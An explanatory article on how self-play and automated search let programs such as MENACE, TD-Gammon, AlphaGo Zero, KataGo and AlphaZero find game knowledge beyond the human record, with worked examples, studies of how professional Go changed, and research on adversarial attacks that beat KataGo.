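# Self-play and automated search that found knowledge beyond the human record

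## How a machine can learn something nobody has written down

Most AI systems today learn from what people have written, drawn, coded or played. A smaller group, with roots in the 1950s, generates its own material to learn from. The program tries something, an automatic test scores the attempt, and the program shifts towards whatever scored well. Such programs have found opening moves in Go and chess, faster ways to multiply matrices and sort numbers, record-setting mathematical objects, and proofs of famous open problems, none of which appeared in any human source. Chess allows a direct comparison of the two approaches because researchers have built chess programs that use each one.

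In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained a small language model on 16 million games that people had played on Lichess, a free chess server. The model received each game as a string of characters in standard notation and learned only to predict the next character. Karvonen did not give it the rules, a picture of the board or the aim of the game. After training, 99.8% of its moves were legal. It won 64% of its games against the weakest setting of Stockfish, a leading chess program. That setting plays at roughly 1,300 on the Elo scale of chess strength, while the training games averaged 1,690. Karvonen could also read the position of the pieces from the network's internal activity, with 99.6% of squares correct.

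The model was still trained to predict moves, and an accurate prediction can be a bad move. When Karvonen started games from boards scrambled by 20 random moves, the model's win rate fell from about 70% to 17%. Adding a pattern typical of highly rated players to the network's activity raised it to 43%. Karvonen tentatively suggests that the model predicted weak moves because a scrambled opening resembles a game between weak players.

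The other learner is AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) gave it the rules of chess but no example games. AlphaZero began with random moves and played against itself. At the end of each game it received a single number, determined by the rules: −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw, +1 for a win. After four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips, it was outperforming a full-strength Stockfish.

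An imitator can sometimes beat the people it imitates. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained chess models only on games by players below a chosen rating. Models trained on players rated up to 1000 or up to 1300 played at about 1500. The gain came from averaging. Suppose that in some position 60 players in 100 find the best move and the other 40 make various different errors. A model that copies those proportions will err 40% of the time, and Zhang and colleagues prove that, under simple assumptions, such a model cannot outscore the best of its sources. A model that always plays the most common move is in effect taking a vote, so it will find the best move every time. But a vote only removes errors that few voters share. If most players misjudge a position in the same way, the model will repeat their mistake. The model trained on players up to 1500 did not exceed its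 data, which Zhang and colleagues link to a lack of diversity in the games. A learner needs some source of correction other than the players to discover what nearly all of them get wrong.

### Generate, check, keep, build

AlphaZero corrected itself using the final score of each game, in a loop that recurs in every case below. The system generates candidates, which may be moves, formulas, programs or proofs, and checks them. It keeps the best, or becomes more likely to produce similar ones, then generates the next candidates from that improved position.

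Michie (1963), in *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning*, describes MENACE, a device made of matchboxes that learned to play the opening side at noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe). It had one box for each of the 287 essentially different positions that the opening player can face, and each box held coloured beads, one colour for each possible move. To choose a move, the operator shook the box for the current position and tilted it, and the colour of the first bead to reach the front determined the move. After a win, the operator added three beads of the colour played to each box used in the game. After a draw, the operator added one bead of that colour to each box, and after a defeat, removed the bead that had been played.

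The empty board has only three distinct moves (centre, corner and side), and its box began with four beads for each. Boxes for later positions began with fewer beads per move, down to one by the opening player's fourth turn. The table shows how one game changes the probability of repeating a move, for a box with three possible moves.

| | At the start | After a win | After a draw | After a defeat |
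|---|---|---|---|---|
| First turn, four beads per move | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 15 (47%) | 5 of 13 (38%) | 3 of 11 (27%) |
| Fourth turn, one bead per move | 1 of 3 (33%) | 4 of 6 (67%) | 2 of 4 (50%) | 0 of 2 (0%) |

Late moves change faster than early ones. Michie intended this because he thought the last move before a defeat probably contributed more to it than the first.

MENACE first played against a person. Michie then had a computer simulate the scheme and play both sides, at about a game a second. The program stored odds instead of beads. If it chooses between two moves with probabilities 2/5 and 3/5, the odds on the first are 2 to 3. Suppose a win doubles the odds and a defeat halves them. Winning with the first move then changes its odds to 4 to 3 and raises its probability from 0.40 to 0.57, while losing changes the odds to 1 to 3 and cuts the probability to 0.25. The game favoured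 the opening player by about two to one when both sides moved at random. Once both sides were learning, each reached near-expert play after a few hundred games, although nobody had shown the program a good game.

Two details of Michie's experiment matter for much larger systems. In runs where one side learned against a random opponent, the learner never became infallible. Michie blamed rewards that were too strong, which made the program settle on early conclusions and never fully abandon them. A system that only repeats what has worked stops testing whether something else works better. Michie also changed the scoring so that each result counted relative to the recent average. A draw then earned a reward after a run of defeats and a penalty after a run of wins, so the standard rose as the player improved.

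Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the standard textbook, treat the same game in a way closer to modern practice. Their program keeps a table with an estimated chance of winning from every position. Won positions have the value 1, lost or drawn ones 0, and all others start at 0.5. It usually moves to the position with the highest value, and occasionally tries another move at random. After each ordinary move it nudges the value V of the earlier position towards that of the later one:

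V(earlier) ← V(earlier) + α × [V(later) − V(earlier)]

where α is a small fraction that sets the speed of learning. Let α be 0.1. The first time a position leads to an immediate win, its value goes from 0.5 to 0.5 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.55. When a later game passes through that position, the one before it moves from 0.5 to 0.505. Repeated over many games, information about who won seeps back from the end of the game to the opening, and the program can prefer a good early move without searching through everything that might follow.

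### The terms

Michie's simulation and AlphaZero both use self-play, in which a program learns from games or tasks against copies of itself, with no human examples. They also use reinforcement learning, which makes a system's actions more or less likely according to the reward they earned. Sutton and Barto contrast this with learning from labelled examples of correct behaviour. In unfamiliar situations, where learning would be most useful, there may be nobody who can supply the labels.

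Automated search runs the same loop but doesn't necessarily train a player. A machine generates many candidate solutions and keeps those that score best. In the evolutionary version, the best candidates and random variations on them form the next generation. Sutton and Barto regard this as wasteful for games, because it judges a whole way of playing by its results and ignores what happened during the games. A win even gives credit to moves that the player never made. This matters less for a formula or a short program, which may have only a single score and no sequence of moves to learn from.

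Every method depends on how candidates are scored. A checker is a procedure that automatically determines whether a candidate is right, or how good it is. The rules of a game can serve as a checker. So can a test suite, which runs code on prepared inputs and compares the outputs with the correct ones, or a proof assistant, software such as Lean that checks every logical step of a proof written in a formal language. A field is checkable if most questions of interest in it have a reliable checker that takes few resources to run.

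The idea is nearly as old as machine learning. In 1959, Samuel reported a program that learned to play checkers (draughts) better than he could after eight or ten hours of machine play. He supplied the rules, a sense of what counted as progress, and a rough list of board features that might matter, and found that letting the program play both sides worked especially well early on. He also wrote that a suitable task needs, among other things, a definite goal and definite, known rules. Many problems of economic importance lack such rules, he added, and that is still a limitation.

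The human record is everything that people have written down or otherwise stored, including game archives, code and published mathematics. It leaves out much of what people know, such as craft skills taught by demonstration. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns from this record by predicting a vast amount of mostly human text, much as Karvonen's model learned to predict chess games. Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2022), in *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration*, argue that any fixed data set, even one on the scale of the internet, is incomplete because there is no end to the facts about the world, and that it goes out of date as the world changes. They expect the hard part of AI to move from learning from data to choosing what data to learn from. They also warn that a simulator with fixed limits confines a learner just as a fixed data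 set does. A program that plays itself at chess explores only chess, however long it plays. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) makes the related point that AlphaZero used one learning method to master chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, but needed a separately trained network for each, and the chess network cannot play Go well.

### Three senses of "new"

People who call a machine's result new may mean that it is absent from the human record, that it is known to be better than anything in the record, or that people now understand something they did not before. A result is new in one of these senses but not another more often than one might expect.

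It is easy to produce something that is not in the human record. Karvonen compared 100 games by the language model with its training set, and by the tenth turn none of them matched any game in the set. Chess has so many possible games that this takes no insight, and a beginner's blunders can also produce a new game. Karvonen could check for matches because all 16 million training games were available. Nobody can search the whole human record, so a claim of novelty in mathematics or programming usually rests on experts who know the literature and have found no precedent. Working without human data does not guarantee a new result either. During training, AlphaZero independently discovered each of the twelve openings most popular with human players.

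A result has to pass a comparison before anyone can know it is better: the move wins more often, the method takes fewer steps, or the proof settles a question that the record left open. The checker makes this comparison. Without one, a machine's outputs may well include a superior idea, but nobody can pick it out from the thousands of inferior ones, and the machine has no signal to learn from.

How well people understand what a machine has learned depends on them as well as on the machine. Anyone can open one of Michie's matchboxes and count the beads, but the beads show only which moves did well, not why. What AlphaZero learned is spread across the numerical weights of a neural network, where no one can read it directly. People can use a result they do not understand, but a chess player who copies an engine's move this way struggles once the opponent leaves the expected line. People who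 understand the reason for a result can apply it to positions or problems that the machine never examined. Samuel wanted a game that many people knew partly so that the program's behaviour would make sense to them.

Each of the nine cases ahead therefore raises three questions: whether the result was absent from the human record, whether anyone could show that it was better, and how well people understood it. Seven of the cases have an easy, reliable way to check results. The other two, the negotiation game Diplomacy and the search for new materials, do not.

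### A second store of knowledge?

Some of the people behind the game-playing systems expect the same approach to work far beyond games. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the textbook on reinforcement learning, have written that the knowledge available from human data in mathematics, coding and science is "rapidly approaching a limit", as Crouse (2025) reports in *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?*. Silver has since co-founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, which plans to build superintelligence with the methods that DeepMind used for games. The company is valued at $5 billion, according to Kahn (2026) in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*.

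An overhang is a stock of existing resources that a new process can draw on quickly, producing a sudden gain. Humanity's accumulated knowledge was a cultural overhang for AI, because language models absorbed much of what people had built up over thousands of years in a few years of pretraining. That can happen only once on such a scale, since new human writing arrives slowly by comparison. There may also be a second overhang, a large body of attainable knowledge that nobody has recorded and that AI could collect quickly by its own efforts. Quintin Pope's essay *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* raises this possibility with a hypothetical in which AI systems seek out their own training data. In chess, a program needed only the rules and a few hours to collect such knowledge. It is hardest to judge whether a second overhang exists in areas like medicine, politics or running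 a company, where most of what people would like to know comes with no rules for scoring an answer.

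## Backgammon and Go: self-taught programs that changed expert opening play

In the early 1990s, a backgammon program that had learned by playing against itself led experts to give up an opening play that nearly all of them had used for 30 years. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes how the program learned and why experts came to trust it.

Backgammon is a race in which two players move their checkers around a board in opposite directions, according to dice rolls. A player who lands on a lone enemy checker sends it back to the far end. Looking many moves ahead is impractical because each turn has 21 possible rolls, with about 20 legal moves for each. A program therefore has to judge positions without working out everything that might follow. Programmers had usually built that judgement by consulting experts at length or by training on their games. Tesauro's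 earlier program, Neurogammon, learned from expert games and reached a strong intermediate level. But experts can be wrong, and Tesauro notes that over the previous 20 years backgammon players had reversed many beliefs they once held almost unanimously.

TD-Gammon used the same principle as Sutton and Barto's program for noughts and crosses, shifting the value of each position towards the value of the one after it. Backgammon has more than 10^20 positions, far too many for a table, so a small neural network supplied the values. The network calculates an expected result from the position on the board, using adjustable numbers called weights. After each move, the program changed the weights by

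Δw = α × [Y(t+1) − Y(t)] × [sum over k from 1 to t of λ^(t−k) × ∇Y(k)]

Y(t) is the expected result at move t, α again sets the speed of learning, and ∇Y(k) measures how a small change in each weight would alter the estimate for position k. The number λ, between 0 and 1, determines how strongly a change in the estimate corrects the estimates for earlier positions. If λ is 0.7, a change between moves 20 and 21 corrects the estimate at move 20 at full strength, at move 19 at 70% strength and at move 18 at 49%. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces Y(t+1).

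The network chose the moves for both sides, starting from random weights. Early games could last thousands of moves, compared with the usual 50 or 60 in games between people. Within a few thousand games, the network had learned elementary tactics, such as hitting lone checkers and not leaving its own exposed. After 200,000 games, a version that received only the number of checkers on each point had caught up with Neurogammon. The versions that played against the world's best players also received Neurogammon's hand-made features encoding expert concepts, so their strength did not come from self-play alone. Version 2.1 lost a 40-game session against Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by a single point.

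### The opening play that experts abandoned

On an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1, experts nearly always used the 1 to "slot", moving a checker from their 6 point to their 5 point, where it stood alone. This carried a high risk of a hit but gave them a strong position if the opponent missed. TD-Gammon's analysis favoured "splitting" the two rearmost checkers by moving one from the 24 point to the 23 point. Robertie published the analysis in 1992, and a few top players tried the split and did well with it in tournaments. By 1995, according to Tesauro, slotting had virtually disappeared from tournament play.

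Any player could have seen that the split was possible; the discovery was that it was better. The evidence came from a rollout, in which a program plays each candidate position to the end thousands of times with different dice and compares the average results. This check is slightly circular, because the program makes all the moves and could consistently misplay one kind of position. Tesauro reports that experts had nevertheless found rollouts reliable in most ordinary positions, even with weaker programs. The tournament successes were a separate but less exact test.

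Players also drew general lessons from TD-Gammon. In the final of the 1988 World Cup, Joe Sylvester, then the highest-rated player in the world, rolled 4-4 and made a play that three expert commentators approved. TD-Gammon later recommended a different play, which its rollout estimated to be better by nearly a tenth of a point per game. Experts concluded that holding the 17 point, deep in the opponent's half of the board, was worth more than most of them had realised, and they could apply that idea in positions the program had never analysed.

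Tesauro thought the dice had helped TD-Gammon learn, because random rolls kept pushing it into unfamiliar positions. He warned that in a game without dice, a program training against itself might explore only a narrow range of positions and develop a terrible strategy that still worked against itself. Go has no dice, and early results were poor. Schraudolph, Dayan and Sejnowski (1994), in *Temporal Difference Learning of Position Evaluation in the Game of Go*, added randomness to the choice of moves, but their basic network still needed 659,000 games to narrowly beat a weak public program. Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver later described a "lingering disappointment" that nobody had repeated TD-Gammon's success in Othello, Go or chess.

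### AlphaGo and move 37

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and the one who surrounds more of the board wins. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. There are about 94 quadrillion different ways to play the first seven moves (Beheim, 2025, *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*).

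DeepMind's AlphaGo had a policy network, which gave a probability for each possible move, and a value network, which estimated who would win. According to Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Learns to Learn Entirely on Its Own*, the policy network first learned to predict the moves in about 100,000 games by strong amateurs. It then improved through reinforcement learning, while the value network learned from self-play. During a game, AlphaGo used both networks to search through possible continuations. It beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015, and a stronger version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one in March 2016.

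The most famous move of that match was AlphaGo's 37th in the second game. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann et al., 2022) reports that AlphaGo, which had been trained on human games, put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo played it anyway because it selected moves for their prospects of winning. The estimate doesn't measure how good the move was, and although AlphaGo won the game, one win can't establish how much the move contributed.

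Two games later, AlphaGo did not anticipate Lee's 78th move. It followed the move with an error and lost its only game of the match, according to *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a study of language models as judges of chess positions. The match that produced a celebrated machine discovery also gave an early sign that a very strong program can mishandle an unexpected position.

### AlphaGo Zero: learning from its own search

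In October 2017, DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, a version of AlphaGo that used no human games and began with random play. As *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes, the researchers gave the program the rules, a method of scoring finished games, and the fact that rotating or reflecting the board changes nothing important.

AlphaGo Zero uses a single network, which takes the current position and the seven before it and calculates a probability p for every possible move, including a pass, and a value v between −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) and +1 (a certain win). The program improves on these initial estimates with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Earlier programs evaluated new positions partly by playing fast, random games from them, but AlphaGo Zero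 relies on v.

For each move a from a position s, the search keeps the network's probability P, the number of visits N, and the average value Q of the positions it has reached through that move. Each simulation starts from the current position and repeatedly takes the move with the highest score:

Q(s,a) + c × P(s,a) × √(total visits to all moves from s) / (1 + N(s,a))

When the path reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it, and the program updates the averages for every move on the path. The second part of the score favours moves that the network rates highly and the search has seldom tried. It shrinks as the search visits a move more often, so the search will keep returning to a move only if its results are good. The constant c sets the balance between the two parts.

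Suppose there are three legal moves, A, B and C, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Let c be 1. The table follows six simulations, with values from the viewpoint of the player choosing the move. All scores start at zero, so we break the tie by searching the most probable move, A, first.

| Simulation | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Move tried | Value of new position |
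|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A | +0.2 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | A | −0.4 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.14 | B | +0.3 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.17 | B | +0.5 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.20 | B | +0.3 |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.22 | B | +0.5 |

The first simulation values A at 0.2. The second goes one move deeper and finds a strong reply for the opponent, which lowers A's average to (0.2 − 0.4) / 2 = −0.1 and its score to −0.1 + 0.6 × √2 / 3 = 0.18. B, still untried, scores 0 + 0.3 × √2 / 1 = 0.42, so the search switches to B and stays there because the results are good. After six simulations, A has two visits, B has four and C has none. The program plays B, the most visited move, although the network had given A twice B's probability.

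If the averages for A and B stayed the same, C would not get its first visit until about the 24th simulation. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move, but a Go position can have hundreds of legal moves, and the search may never try one to which the network gives a very low probability. During training, the program therefore mixed random noise, with a weight of 25%, into the probabilities for the moves available in the current position. For the first 30 moves of each game, it also chose moves at random in proportion to their visits, so in the example it would play B two times in three. Both measures counteract the premature settling that Michie noticed at noughts and crosses.

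Because the visit counts are usually a better guide than the probabilities that started the search, the network trains on them. For each position in a self-play game, the program stores the share of visits that each move received, π, and the final result, z, which is +1 or −1 for the player to move. It then adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − [sum over moves a of π(a) × log p(a)] + k × ‖θ‖²

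The first term is large if the network's prediction of the winner was far off, and the second is large if its probabilities differ greatly from the search's visits. The last term, in which k is a small constant, keeps the network's weights from growing too large, which helps prevent it from fitting individual games too closely. In the example, π is 0.33 for A, 0.67 for B and 0 for C, and the second term is 0.97. If the network's probabilities changed to 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05, the term would fall to 0.73. If the player went on to win and v had been 0.1, the first term would be (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81.

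The next search starts from better probabilities and values, so it produces better visit counts, and the network trains on those. DeepMind played each new version against the best so far in 400 games, and used the new version to generate further games only if it won more than 55% of them. The search gives detailed guidance about individual moves, but only the final score, which follows from the rules, shows whether the program's judgement was right.

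### What AlphaGo Zero found

AlphaGo Zero's first training run lasted three days and produced 4.9 million games. After 36 hours, it was outperforming the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. After 72 hours, it beat that version by 100 games to 0 under the conditions used in the match against Lee. A second run, with a larger network, lasted 40 days and produced 29 million games. The table compares the versions on the Elo scale, on which a 200-point lead corresponds to a 75% chance of winning.

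| Version | Human games in training | Notable result | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Yes | Beat Fan Hui, October 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Yes | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1, March 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes, as a starting point | Beat top professionals 60–0 online, January 2017 | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | None | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 | 5,185 |

Without any search, the AlphaGo Zero network had a rating of only 3,055. Much of the full program's strength came from searching through continuations during the game, so even a person who perfectly understood the network's weights would not have played as well as the full program.

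Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict moves from a collection of human games. On a separate set of professional games, it predicted 54.3% of the moves correctly, compared with 49.0% for the self-taught network from the three-day run. The self-taught program was nevertheless the stronger player within 24 hours of training. Its network also had a lower error in predicting who would win the professional games, 0.177 against 0.207. Imitation alone would be unlikely to produce this combination of weaker move prediction and stronger outcome prediction.

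During the three-day run, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered much of the human record. At 3 hours it played like a beginner, greedily capturing stones, and by 19 hours its games showed a grasp of territory and of which groups could survive. It was late to learn the ladder, a chain of threatened captures that can run across the whole board and one of the first things people learn. It also found five well-known joseki, the standard corner sequences of professional play. The corner sequence it played most often was a weak one at 10 hours, but at 47 hours it was the 3-3 invasion, which professionals also play often. Later the program switched to a new variation of that invasion.

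AlphaGo Zero dropped the familiar sequences because its search and results came to favour others. This is good evidence that the replacements suited a player of its strength, able to handle the complicated fighting that may follow, but weaker evidence about what is best for human players, who may handle the older positions better.

### Professional play after AlphaGo

Lee Sedol said after the match that AlphaGo's moves had made him wonder whether the moves he knew were right. Strong programs became freely available in 2017, so professionals could test their own ideas against a player better than any human. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined how professional play changed, using more than 5.8 million moves from 1950 to 2021.

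Shin and colleagues used KataGo, a free program that learned through self-play much as AlphaGo Zero did, to test whether professionals as a group have improved. Winning percentages cannot show this, because every game between two professionals has one winner and one loser. For each of the first 60 moves of a game, the researchers compared the winning chances after the human's move with those after KataGo's preferred move. A move's decision quality is 100 minus the difference in percentage points. If KataGo's move would give a 54% chance of winning and the human's move gives 51%, the score is 97.

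Shin and colleagues measured novelty by finding the first move in each game that produced a sequence absent from all earlier games in the collection. They subtracted that move's number from 60, so a game whose first new sequence came at move 10 scored 50, and one whose first came at move 20 scored 40.

The quality of Go players' decisions changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016. Players also began to leave known sequences earlier. Before AlphaGo, novel moves, meaning those absent from the earlier record, were on average 0.61 points worse than other moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, novel moves improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60, so novel moves were only about 0.09 points worse.

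Memorising the programs' recommended moves may explain part of the improvement in human play, especially in the first few moves, but Shin and colleagues found evidence that players did more than copy. When they removed the roughly 40% of human moves that matched KataGo's choice, the remaining moves still showed the improvement. Quality also rose between moves 21 and 50, by which point 99% of games have diverged from all earlier recorded games, so players were unlikely to be repeating memorised answers. They also added to the collection 600,000 moves from games between programs, dated just before AlphaGo's arrival, so that human moves copied from such games would no longer count as new. The rise in novelty barely changed.

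These data cannot establish that AI caused the improvement. They compare professionals before and after a date, with no control group of players unexposed to the programs, so anything else that changed at the same time could have contributed. Shin and colleagues leave open whether AI increased novelty and whether novelty then improved the moves. The study also used KataGo, itself a self-taught program, to rate the moves, so players who adopt the style of such programs will tend to score well.

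Other work makes it more likely that the programs caused the improvement. *Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment in which Korean players serving in the army, without access to the new programs, did not improve significantly while their peers did. Military service may have affected their practice in other ways, but the comparison addresses the lack of a control group. The same article reports research by Choi and colleagues, which found that the quality of moves stayed fairly stable until a free program appeared in early 2017, then rose by two percentage points in less than two years. Younger players gained much more than older ones. The timing suggests that studying with a program mattered more than having seen AlphaGo win.

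The changes look smaller over a longer period. Beheim analysed 118,348 games from 1600 to 2024, concentrating on the first moves, and found that AI had disrupted people's choice of openings only modestly and briefly. The variety of openings had peaked in the early 1980s, and its decline began well before superhuman programs, as *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026) points out. These results are compatible with those of Shin and colleagues, since players can place their first stones in the usual corners and still depart from old sequences a few moves later.

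*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) measures how strongly the unsettled parts of the board depend on one another in professional games from 1980 to 2026. By this measure, positions began to grow more complicated around 2008, when Go programs were much weaker, and complexity peaked between 2016 and 2019. Players kept more of the board unresolved after 2016 than before, but comparing only those two periods would credit AlphaGo with a trend that was already under way.

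Humans had also been moving towards machine-like play for much longer. Brinkmann and colleagues cite a replay of games from the past 300 years, in which the human players' moves matched those of a program similar to AlphaGo Zero more and more often over time, with a steep rise from 2017. Since no such program existed for most of that period, the earlier rise suggests that generations of players had slowly found some of what self-play found in days.

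### Positions that KataGo misjudges

KataGo can beat any human professional in an ordinary game, but Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, made it lose to a very weak player. They trained this player, an adversary program, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

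The first adversary led KataGo to pass too early, ending the game while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules used for computer Go. Wang and colleagues blocked this by restricting when KataGo could pass, then trained a new adversary against the corrected program. The new adversary induced KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones around a small enemy group, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

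This adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo searched 4,096 steps per move, a setting at which it plays well above the best human level. With ten million steps, which would take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer, KataGo still lost 36 of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo. Yet human amateurs beat the adversary easily, because it plays badly except when its opponent misjudges a ring.

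People could also learn the trick. One of the researchers, an expert player, studied the adversary's games and then, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. The researcher won even after giving KataGo nine extra stones, a handicap with which a professional would almost never lose. Other players used the same approach to defeat several other leading Go programs. People understood this discovery more fully than move 37, since they could explain why it worked and use it themselves.

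KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where the attack was already under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning, losing all 50 games in one test. Wang and colleagues then trained it further, and it won 47% of games against an updated KataGo at 4,096 search steps.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three more thorough defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first was KataGo's own approach, after more than a year of additional training on ring positions. The second alternated between training an attacker and training a defender for nine rounds. The third replaced KataGo's type of network, which builds up a representation of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. Tseng and colleagues then trained new adversaries against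 each defended program.

| Defence | Search steps per move by the defended program | Games won by a new adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Extra training on ring positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| A different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

All of these adversaries used some form of ring. The variations look trivial to people, who can defend against each about equally well, but a program trained against one remained vulnerable to the next. Tseng and colleagues also found an attack without a ring, in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones and then could not recapture because the rules forbid repeating a position. The defences still made attacks harder. One adversary trained against the nine-round defender won 81% of games at 512 steps but only 4% at 4,096.

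The vision transformer's failure suggests that the type of network is not the cause. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause, though they do not rule out a more general weakness of neural networks. A program that plays only against copies of itself faces opponents with the same weaknesses. If neither side can attack a ring, building one goes unpunished, and the final scores do nothing to correct the error. Tesauro had feared something similar for games without dice. In theory, an idealised form of self-play in a two-player game reaches a strategy that no opponent can exploit, though this guarantee does not extend to games with more players, such as Diplomacy. KataGo's self-play, even over millions of games, evidently fell short of that ideal.

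The rules of Go score every finished game correctly, but in self-play they were applied only to the games that took place, which left a gap where self-play did not go. Professionals and enthusiasts used KataGo for years after its release in 2019 without exposing this weakness, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited it before them. Finding it required an opponent with a different aim. Self-taught knowledge can therefore greatly exceed the human record on average and still omit something that amateurs easily grasp.

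The gap probably matters less for the opening knowledge that professionals took from these programs. Every self-play game includes an opening, so training tests the program's opening moves millions of times, whereas the attacks depend on unusual formations that develop later in the game. A player can have good reason to trust a program's choice of corner sequence, but much less to trust its evaluation of a position that two strong players would rarely reach.

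## Chess: where AlphaZero agreed with human theory and where it departed from it

Computers had been outplaying the best human chess players for about 20 years when AlphaZero appeared in late 2017. The earlier programs judged positions with rules that strong players had helped to write, so they were largely applying human knowledge at great speed. AlphaZero taught itself to judge positions, using the same combination of self-play and tree search as AlphaGo Zero. Researchers could then compare the chess knowledge it had developed independently in hours with what people had learned over centuries.

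### The match with Stockfish

DeepMind reported in 2018 that AlphaZero had played 1,000 games against Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, winning 155, losing 6 and drawing 839. Counting a draw as half a point, AlphaZero scored 57%, equivalent to a lead of about 50 Elo points. It also won matches that started from common human openings, and matches against a newer version of Stockfish and a version of Stockfish with a strong library of opening moves.

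Each program had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move. Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores, while AlphaZero ran on 44 cores and four of Google's specialised chips. The hardware was too different to match exactly, but AlphaZero won while examining far fewer positions, about 60,000 a second compared with Stockfish's 60 million.

AlphaZero's developers gave it the rules of chess, a learning method, a network design and training settings they had chosen by comparing alternatives. They gave it no human games and no advice about what makes a position good. Training took about nine hours.

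Matthew Sadler, a grandmaster who studied thousands of AlphaZero's games, noticed that its pieces swarmed around the enemy king. AlphaZero also gave up pieces and pawns early in the game for long-term advantages. An unusual style does not prove that a program has found new knowledge, so other researchers examined the network itself.

### Human concepts in the network

*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) looked for familiar chess concepts in the network. Vladimir Kramnik, world champion from 2000 to 2007, was a co-author. The team treated a concept as any rule that turns a position into a number. For example, "Does the player to move have both bishops?" gives 1 or 0, while "mobility" gives a score for how freely one side's pieces can move compared with the other's. The team took some concepts from an older version of Stockfish and programmed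 116 more themselves.

The network processes a position in 20 main layers, each of which produces 16,384 numbers called activations. For every concept and layer, the researchers trained a linear probe, a simple formula that tries to recover the concept from the activations z:

g(z) = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b

Training fits the probe's weights w and constant b, with a penalty that keeps most weights at zero, while AlphaZero's network stays fixed. For a yes-or-no concept, a further step turns the probe's output into a probability.

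The positions came from 100,000 human games in the archive of ChessBase, a chess software company. Most probes learned from about 100,000 positions, and the researchers then tested them on others. For concepts with a numerical score, they measured success by

r² = 1 − (squared error of the probe) / (squared error of always guessing the average)

A perfect probe scores 1, and one that does no better than guessing the average scores 0. Because some concepts are easy to read straight from the board, McGrath and colleagues also trained probes on the raw position and on an untrained network. If a probe on the trained network scores higher than both, the improvement must come from something the network learned.

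Many human concepts became much easier to recover from AlphaZero's network after about 32,000 of its million training steps. By step 64,000, even Stockfish's overall score for a position, which combines many separate judgements, could be predicted from the middle layers with an r² above 0.75.

A concept can be present in the network without affecting its judgement. McGrath and colleagues therefore also tried to predict v, the network's estimate of who will win, from human concepts alone. One version used only the difference d between the two sides' numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens:

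v ≈ tanh(w₁d(pawns) + w₂d(knights) + w₃d(bishops) + w₄d(rooks) + w₅d(queens) + b)

The function tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to +1, the same range as v. Dividing each weight by the pawn's weight gives each piece's value in pawns. Although AlphaZero was never told the relative values of the pieces, these values settled close to the ones people use, in which a knight or bishop is worth about 3 pawns, a rook 5 and a queen 9.

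| Training steps | What the researchers found |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | Material and space begin to predict the network's evaluation |
| After 8,000 | King safety, threats and mobility begin to predict it, and matter much more from 32,000 |
| 25,000 to 60,000 | The network comes to favour standard opening moves |
| 128,000 | The values of the pieces are close to the usual human ones |

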